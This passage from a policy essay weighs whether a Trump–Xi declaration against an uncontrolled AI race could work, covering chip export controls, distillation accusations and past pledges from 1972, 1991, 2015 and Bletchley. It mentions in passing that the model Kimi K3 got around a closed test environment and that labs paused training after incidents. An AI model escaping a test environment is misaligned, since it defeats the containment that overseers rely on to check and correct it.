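Bessent has made the fuller case for racing. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, just over two weeks before Xi's visit, he said at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, appear to be aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which may explain some of the dramatic language.

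Bessent argued against slowing down in remarks quoted by NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Someone who thought an uncontrolled race would be ruinous could still predict that China won't pause. If that prediction were Bessent's only reason for not pausing, evidence of Chinese restraint might change his mind.

Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He assumes that whoever has the technology also decides what it does. Under the no-winner claim, that isn't true of systems nobody can control. His remark is probably the clearest statement of disagreement by either government, though he was speaking about AI in general.

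Trump's and Bessent's arguments are also hard to reconcile. If the United States leads by a year or more, as Trump says, it could slow down for several months and stay ahead. The administration's best answer is that the lead may be smaller than Trump claims, or easy to lose. In April, The Cipher Brief put it at two or three months, and Chinese companies can shorten it by learning from American models. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training that summer without waiting for China to do the same.

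The administration's internal disagreements about how to compete are over selling American chips to China. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours the sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he wants to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although China would then make its own. None of the three disputes that there is a race or that it matters who wins.

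The premise has more support in Congress and in the industry than in the White House. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. VOA quotes both Wang and Ansari. Wang had earlier co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which plans for a contest between states, so concern about losing control does not rule out such planning.

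### Control, with conditions

Xi's public position is easier to reconcile with a declaration. In Washington and again in Shenzhen, he asked for human control of AI, and Chinese officials regularly say they want international cooperation on governance. In May, Guo said the two countries should promote both governance and development. But Xi has not asked anyone to stop building more capable systems, and for years he has told his officials that China must seize the initiative in AI and become self-reliant in its core technologies.

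A China Central Television post before the September talks in effect set two conditions. Washington should separate genuine threats from technological competition, and it should first show that its rules work on American companies. The first condition would keep safety talks from becoming a reason for more export controls. The second puts the burden of proof on the United States, where most of the known incidents began.

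These demands are reasonable, but they would also let Beijing treat loss of control as mostly an American problem, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also got around a closed test environment. A post by a state-owned broadcaster is also less authoritative than a government statement. Both governments held the talks anyway, so the conditions were an opening position rather than an ultimatum.

China's main complaint is that American export controls serve to hold it back. The latest dispute is over the chip rules that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

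The complaint is largely accurate. Bessent told the House committee that AI runs on advanced chips, that the United States has a substantial lead in them, and that keeping them from other countries was therefore very important. American officials do not hide that they want to keep China behind, though they give security reasons for wanting the lead, including Chinese military uses and cyberattacks.

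Export controls are compatible with a sincere declaration, since a government could believe that nobody should build uncontrollable AI and also want its rival to have fewer chips, as Beall does. But to Beijing, the combination can look like an attempt to freeze the race while America is ahead. China would be accepting a limit on the most advanced AI when, by Trump's account, only American companies are near it. This is probably why Chinese officials prefer to talk about control and cooperation, which do not imply that China should stay in second place.

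Beijing imposes restrictions of its own. The Star notes that it blocked Meta from acquiring a Chinese-founded AI agent tool. It also has strong leverage through rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers need.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A declaration would mean less if only one of the two countries were in the race it described. The evidence on China's aims is mixed, and it differs between the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies.

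Chinese government policy mainly promotes the wide use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covered factories, hospitals and schools, and set no deadline for AGI. Kulacki argued the same year that China and the United States were racing towards different ends.

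Chinese decisions about chips are stronger evidence, because they delayed access to computing power. The Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Lee writes that Chinese officials delayed purchases while they debated whether access would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Leading Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, but security officials wanted American chips to be a short-term stopgap at most. In November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to Reuters.

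If Beijing expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world within a few years, it would hardly turn away computing power its best laboratories wanted. It seems to be preparing for a long competition in which independence matters more than speed. Another possible explanation is that officials badly want superintelligence but fear that Washington would cut off the chips at the decisive moment. That would still suggest they do not think the moment is close.

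Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Chinese developers also publish models that come close to American ones and cost users much less. Companies can pursue superintelligence even if no official plan mentions it, and Beijing has not told these companies to stop.

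Some Chinese commentators do describe a race, in defensive terms. Victor Gao, a vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was so committed to AI leadership. Gao is not an official, but like Bessent he thinks his own country has to push ahead because the other would misuse a lead.

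Lee expects Beijing to both tighten rules on AI agents and speed up their development, since it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. This seems the best short description of Chinese policy. The government is competing hard in AI and supports companies that want to build superintelligence, but there is little public evidence of a state crash programme to build it first.

If that is right, Bessent's prediction that China won't pause AI in general is true but somewhat beside the point, because a declaration need not ask for a general pause. His prediction doesn't settle whether China would hold back the few systems that might escape control. The chip decisions suggest that Beijing is willing to give up some speed for a kind of security it values, but it has not had to show the same willingness over loss of control.

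### The charge of bad faith

Each government has reasons to suspect that the other talks about safety to gain an advantage. Shortly before the May summit, for example, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, in a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, said that companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The method at issue is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Bessent calls "distillation" a polite scientific term for stealing.

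The agencies described the scale of the copying in enough detail to make it easy to believe, but they were less sure of the Chinese government's role, saying only that the companies had "potentially" acted with its awareness. Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to catch up cheaply, but not that China would break a promise about uncontrolled AI.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, goes much further, claiming that Beijing wants AI arms control in order to cheat. On this view, China would sign limits and secretly break them while the United States complied. The theory is coherent, and the 2026 agreements contain nothing that would detect cheating, since neither government has described a way to check what the other does.

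However, China's behaviour does not fit very well with the theory that it sees arms control as a trap for its rival. If it did, it should be eager for agreements. Yet it took more than a year to accept one sentence on nuclear launch, turned down the Seoul blueprint on military AI and has consistently refused to negotiate a three-way treaty on reducing nuclear arms. It has publicly asked the United States to regulate American companies more strictly, as a condition for talks. Stricter regulation would suit a country hoping to catch up, but a government setting a trap would be unlikely to ask for it so openly or make talks depend on it.

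The record on autonomous weapons supports a milder suspicion, that China might agree to limits that don't constrain it rather than cheat on ones that do. In 2018 it told a UN meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined such weapons so narrowly that they had to be, among other things, impossible to switch off and indiscriminate in their effects. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could comply with the ban without giving up anything.

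Washington should expect Beijing to take the same approach to an AI declaration, signing sincerely but choosing words that commit it to little. American negotiators can check a draft for such wording, whereas they could not detect a secret intention to cheat until too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' suspicion that Beijing uses AI dialogues to seek technology also has better support than the cheating theory, since Chinese delegates pressed for relief from export controls in Geneva in 2024.

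Chinese distrust also has both good and weak grounds. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies before the Beijing summit. Trump promises cooperation and then says he will not open anything up. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after Shenzhen that the summit would not change America's fundamental choice to compete. He also said that China need not "harbour excessive illusions", nearly the same phrase Bessent had used about China nine days earlier.

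The suspicion that American warnings about AI are hype or a pretext has become harder to defend. American companies disclosed embarrassing incidents and interrupted their own training, which they would not have done merely to keep a model from China. Chinese officials appear to have noticed, since their view of Mythos changed considerably within weeks.

Two governments that distrust each other can share a belief about AI, but each will find it hard to show the other that it holds that belief. Xi can call for human control because he fears losing it, or because the phrase puts pressure on the country in the lead. Trump can promise guardrails because the incidents alarmed him, or because voters were angry. Their public statements so far fit either motive.

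| Statement | President | Has he made it? | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans must stay in control | Trump | Only for military decisions, and only by Bessent's account | 19 November 2026 | VOA |
| Humans must stay in control | Xi | Yes, for AI in general | 24 September and 19 November 2026 | The Business Times and Global Times |
| Loss of control is a shared danger | Trump | Not clearly; he said the technology "may be too super" and promised joint guardrails | 20 November 2026 | KJZZ |
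| Loss of control is a shared danger | Xi | Partly; he urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks | 19 November 2026 | Global Times |
| The race cannot be won | Trump | No; he said "whoever wins SI wins" | 20 November 2026 | Frudd |
| The race cannot be won | Xi | Not known to have said it of AI; he said it of a new Cold War | 16 November 2024 | Chinese readout of the Lima meeting |

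## Have comparable declarations changed what states did?

Comparable declarations have sometimes been followed by changes in what states did, although those states usually had other reasons to change. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and Chinese hacking of companies stayed low for about two years before it grew again. A vaguer US–Soviet promise in 1972 hardly restrained either country. In 1991 the same two countries announced parallel cuts that took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the only one of the four about AI, led to new research bodies but to no restraint that an outsider could identify.

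### How a non-binding text could work

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home. James Fearon called this an audience cost in a 1994 article on international crises. He argued that voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, which gives rivals a reason to take such threats seriously. His argument may not apply to promises of restraint, because voters who fear China might punish a president for keeping a promise not to race.

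The evidence for audience costs is mixed. In a 2007 survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, disapproval of an imaginary president was about 16 percentage points higher if he threatened to use force and then did nothing than if he had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the same effect in real crises and reported in 2011 that they had found little of it, partly because leaders avoid threats that would trap them. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that autocrats also face audience costs if other members of the elite can remove them, but few people in China could now remove Xi.

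Showing that audience costs work would require a case in which a leader wanted to break a promise but held back because he feared the reaction at home. Such cases are hard to find even if they are common, since a deterred leader never gets punished. Minutes or memoirs are the most likely places to find them.

A declaration can also give officials a mandate. A civil servant who proposes talks with a rival power risks looking naive, but much less so after the president has publicly called for them. Evidence of this effect would be offices, budgets and meetings that officials set up after the declaration, citing it, and that continued after leaders lost interest. The nuclear risk reduction centres that grew out of the 1985 Geneva statement fit this description well.

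Finally, a declaration gives critics a standard to cite. They can accuse a government of breaking its own word, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint that it broke someone else's rule. But the fact that critics cite a declaration does little to show that it influenced the government. For that, the government would have to change its conduct, or at least defend that conduct as consistent with its promise.

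### The cyber theft pledge of 2015

Obama and Xi announced their pledge in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House fact sheet, neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not bar them from spying on each other's governments and armed forces. The two sides also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year.

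The two governments published separate accounts of the promise rather than a joint text. China's is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). But both presidents stated the promise aloud at the same event, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions against individual hackers and companies. According to Obama, Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion Chinese. The word "knowingly" in the promise allowed for that, and also gave both governments a reason not to investigate too closely.

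The best-known test of compliance came from FireEye, a private company that sold network security and investigated break-ins, so it could see what happened to its own customers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) covered 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The report counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 into American networks and 80 elsewhere.

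The fall began well before the pledge. FireEye dated it to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly figures: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. (These must be intrusions still under way in a given month, with long ones counted repeatedly, because otherwise they would soon add up to far more than 262.)

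On those figures, activity fell by over 40 per cent in the fifteen months to July 2015, and by nearly 90 per cent in the next ten. The legal site Lawfare read the same chart as showing fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015, so most of the second fall happened around the time of the summit. FireEye suggests that someone may have arranged a lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. That could explain a drop in September, but not why the numbers were still low the following spring.

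The count of intrusions for the last few months is probably too low. Victims often take months to discover an intrusion (FireEye's investigators put the median at 146 days for 2015), so a report published in June would have missed many that began that spring. Hackers who had learned to hide better would also have appeared to have stopped.

The decline has several rival explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces, bringing their hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. FireEye had embarrassed Beijing in 2013 by tracing years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, and the decline started within weeks. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* includes recollections of those charges from John Carlin, who oversaw the department's campaign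 against economic espionage. Shortly before the summit, American newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

FireEye concluded that the pledge was one point in a series of changes rather than a turning point. The cybersecurity scholar Adam Segal wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that FireEye's report did not prove the deal was working. But some security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

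It was hard to say what would count as breaking the pledge, because it covered only theft intended to help companies, and an investigator can trace stolen files without learning why someone wanted them. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four firms connected with making semiconductors, but FireEye did not observe any data theft from those four. Other groups went after navigation technology, which is useful to both armies and manufacturers. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), an Australian commentary, describes this ambiguity as a "grey zone" around non-compliance.

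By 2018 American officials believed that China was breaking the pledge. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" and that its behaviour had eroded over the past year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since the agreement, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* A few months earlier, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) reported that American intelligence had found continuing Chinese activity "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said About Chinese Economic* quotes this passage to correct press reports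 that the threat had simply kept growing.

The theft resumed as relations were collapsing generally. The Trump administration opened a trade investigation of China in August 2017 and imposed tariffs the following year. Ministers had held three rounds of talks under Obama. Trump's officials replaced these with a similar dialogue, which was held in October 2017 and then seems to have lapsed. So China may have stopped keeping the promise because it no longer expected much in return.

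The pledge did give critics a standard for judging China's conduct. In a December 2018 speech, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the pledge and said that two men working with China's Ministry of State Security had violated it. The men had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, gaining access to clients in at least a dozen countries.

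Other governments could join in the accusations because China had made similar commitments to Britain, Australia and the G20. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the UK government accused parts of the Chinese government of failing to uphold the commitment to Britain. China denied ever supporting the theft of commercial secrets rather than claiming a right to steal them. That response was a modest success for the norm, but there is little sign that the accusations reduced the hacking.

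Most likely, the indictments and China's own reforms started the decline, and the threat of sanctions produced both the pledge and a further fall. The pledge itself probably helped by making clear to Chinese officials which kind of hacking was no longer worth the consequences, but it is hard to credit it with more.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. They promised to exercise restraint and do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They also recognised that efforts to obtain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly", were inconsistent with these aims. This is probably the closest Cold War precedent for a promise not to seek an advantage through uncontrolled AI.

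Neither Nixon nor Brezhnev defined an advantage, and each government used the news and its own spies to judge whether the other was complying. Soviet leaders valued the text as American recognition that they were equals. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that it was a standard for judging Soviet conduct and a basis for resisting violations. Kissinger and Brezhnev could both be satisfied with the text because they had not agreed on what it prohibited.

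The first serious quarrel came in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days in advance and flown their citizens' families out, but they did not warn Washington directly. American critics called this a breach. Both powers then flew weapons to their allies. On 24 October Brezhnev suggested he might send troops alone if Washington would not join him, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Afterwards Kissinger tried to keep Moscow out of the peace negotiations as far as he could, which on any natural reading of the text was an effort to obtain unilateral advantage.

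In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in Angola's civil war. The Soviet Union armed one movement and helped supply the thousands of Cuban soldiers fighting for it, while the CIA secretly funded its rivals. Early the next year, Brezhnev told his party congress that détente, the relaxation of tension with the West, did not abolish the laws of class struggle. By his interpretation, helping a revolution in Africa did not count as seeking advantage over the United States. Within weeks, President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente".

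The political scientist Alexander George called the Basic Principles a pseudo-agreement because they gave a false impression of consensus. They may also have made later quarrels more bitter, since each side had an extra grievance when it found the other doing what it thought both had renounced. Defenders can fairly reply that Moscow and Washington would have clashed over Angola and the Middle East anyway. The safer criticism is that the principles did not restrain either side where it saw a chance to gain.

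The same summit produced a much more successful text. On 25 May 1972 representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules on matters including simulated attacks on the other side's ships and how close vessels could manoeuvre. Officers met every year to review violations, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The agreement was legally binding, so its specific wording may not explain its success alone. But neither side had a court to enforce it, and the same two leaders were behind both texts. Captains also knew what they were required to do and had little to gain from a collision.

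### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He took long-range bombers off alert and invited Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

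These were two separate announcements, with no joint declaration or signed agreement, but the results were large and quick. By July 1992 the United States had brought home all the ground-launched and naval weapons that Bush had promised to withdraw. According to declassified government figures, the total US stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads at the end of September 1991 to 13,708 a year later, a cut of 28 per cent. The number of American short-range weapons eventually fell by about 90 per cent.

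The Soviet reductions are much less certain. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads. By May 1992 Russia said it had collected all the warheads in the other former Soviet republics, and it later claimed to have cut the total by three quarters. No foreign inspectors checked either claim. American officials complained in 2004 that Russia had not fully carried out its pledge on ground-force weapons. Moscow replied, correctly, that the 1991 steps were goodwill gestures and not obligations.

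The two leaders' own interests explain most of this, without audience costs or a mandate. An attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised the question of who controlled thousands of small, portable warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted them gathered somewhere safe. With Germany reunited and Soviet troops leaving eastern Europe, American nuclear artillery in Europe no longer had targets, and the US Navy found its own short-range nuclear weapons a nuisance. Each leader wanted to get rid of weapons whatever the other did, and wanted it more if the other did the same.

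Still, the announcements probably sped up the cuts somewhat. Bush's officials designed the plan in about three weeks, whereas START had taken nine years to negotiate. A public American promise also made it easier for Gorbachev to order his generals to make concessions. He had little time left in office, and a treaty would have come too late for him to sign.

The case shows that verification is not always necessary. Bush could tolerate Soviet cheating because he did not need the weapons he was giving up. This suggests that verification would matter much more to a government giving up an advanced AI system it wanted.

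### The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* quotes its statement that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories recognised that the harm could be catastrophic, but they did not promise to keep AI under control, to build it more slowly or to refrain from anything.

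The signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies, support an international network of research on the most advanced AI, and meet again in 2024. Outsiders could check whether the meeting and the research took place. The summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, including China's, advised on the report, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025.

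Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute still tests models from several countries, so the summit may be part of the reason outsiders know about Kimi K3's misbehaviour. But Britain had set up the institute's predecessor months earlier, and the American institute was part of a programme Biden had already decided on. The declaration gave the officials involved publicity and contacts more than it gave them authority.

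The US–Chinese part of the project weakened first, and neither of the two summits after Bletchley produced a text that both countries accepted. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* notes that China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there. China was also not a member of the international network of safety institutes that governments formed that year. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States refused to.

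In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the month before. In June 2025 his administration renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept testing models. Critics could cite the Bletchley Declaration against Washington, but this did no damage because the declaration contained so little that a government could violate.

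Cooperation continued in some areas. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in March 2024. It also invested more in safety research at home. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his company's. Chinese scientists were already worried about these risks before Bletchley, and models became more capable afterwards, so the declaration may have had nothing to do with the increased investment.

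### The cases compared

| | Basic Principles, 1972 | Withdrawals, 1991 | Cyber pledge, 2015 | Bletchley, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the promise specific? | No | Yes, by type of weapon | Fairly; it named one kind of theft | Only on meetings and research |
| Could others see a breach? | They saw the events but disagreed about what they meant | Partly; Russian storage sites stayed closed | They could trace many intrusions but rarely prove the motive | Only a missed meeting |
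| Did restraint suit each side anyway? | No, outside Europe | Yes, strongly | The United States said it never stole for companies; China had some reasons to cut back | The text asked for hardly any |
| Was there a penalty? | None in the text; the relationship suffered | No | Yes, a credible threat of sanctions | No |
| What happened? | Both sides kept seeking advantage | Large, mostly lasting cuts | A fall that had already begun, then renewed theft | New institutions; no known slowing of AI |

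States acted mainly out of shared interest in 1991 and largely because of the threat of sanctions in 2015. The 2015 case was the only one in which a government appeared to give up something it still wanted, and it did so temporarily and under pressure. The 1972 text contained no definition and no penalty, and it called for two rivals to stop competing in places where both expected to win.

These four cases cannot show how often declarations work, because they were chosen for being well known and resembling the AI proposal in some way. A different four might look better or worse. They also cannot show which features caused the outcomes, since four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways and these cases cover at most four of them. Nobody can test how far hacking would have fallen without the 2015 pledge.

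In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most agreements because they mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. Even a long list of kept promises would therefore be little evidence that promises change what states do. For this reason, the 2015 pledge is more informative than the withdrawals, even though the withdrawals had the better result.

The cases show that states sometimes make large changes without a treaty or inspectors, so binding law is not the only thing that matters. But the signatures of two powerful leaders are not enough on their own to change what states do. A promise can also stop constraining both governments within a few years, even while they still claim to honour it.

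### Can an empty declaration do harm?

Some critics think a weak declaration is worse than none because it takes the place of action. Leaders get a ceremony, the public worries less, and officials who were pressing for something stronger lose their case for it. On this view, a declaration by the two presidents that nobody can win an uncontrolled AI race would make it easier for their countries to continue one.

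Events in 2015 give the objection some support. Obama's officials had prepared sanctions on Chinese companies but imposed none for commercial hacking after the pledge. Three years later, The Hill's *NSA official* still described the agreement as something Washington had reached instead of sanctions. If sanctions would have stopped the theft for longer, the pledge was the worse choice.

But the threat of sanctions seems to have persuaded China to make the promise, and a threat usually has to be withdrawn, or at least suspended, once it has worked. Obama kept the legal power to impose sanctions. Later administrations were still able to bring charges and impose tariffs, and they could cite the pledge as a broken promise. The other texts did not obviously crowd out other measures either. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed two arms agreements three days before the Basic Principles, and Biden issued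 his executive order on AI two days before Bletchley.

A joint declaration would not displace a US–China treaty limiting advanced AI, because no such treaty is close. The more serious danger is that it would give US politicians a reason not to legislate. A senator who would rather not vote on Mark Kelly's military AI bills, for example, could say that Trump and Xi have already settled the matter. The bills' supporters could answer that an unwritten understanding is a reason to legislate, but they would have to win that argument first.
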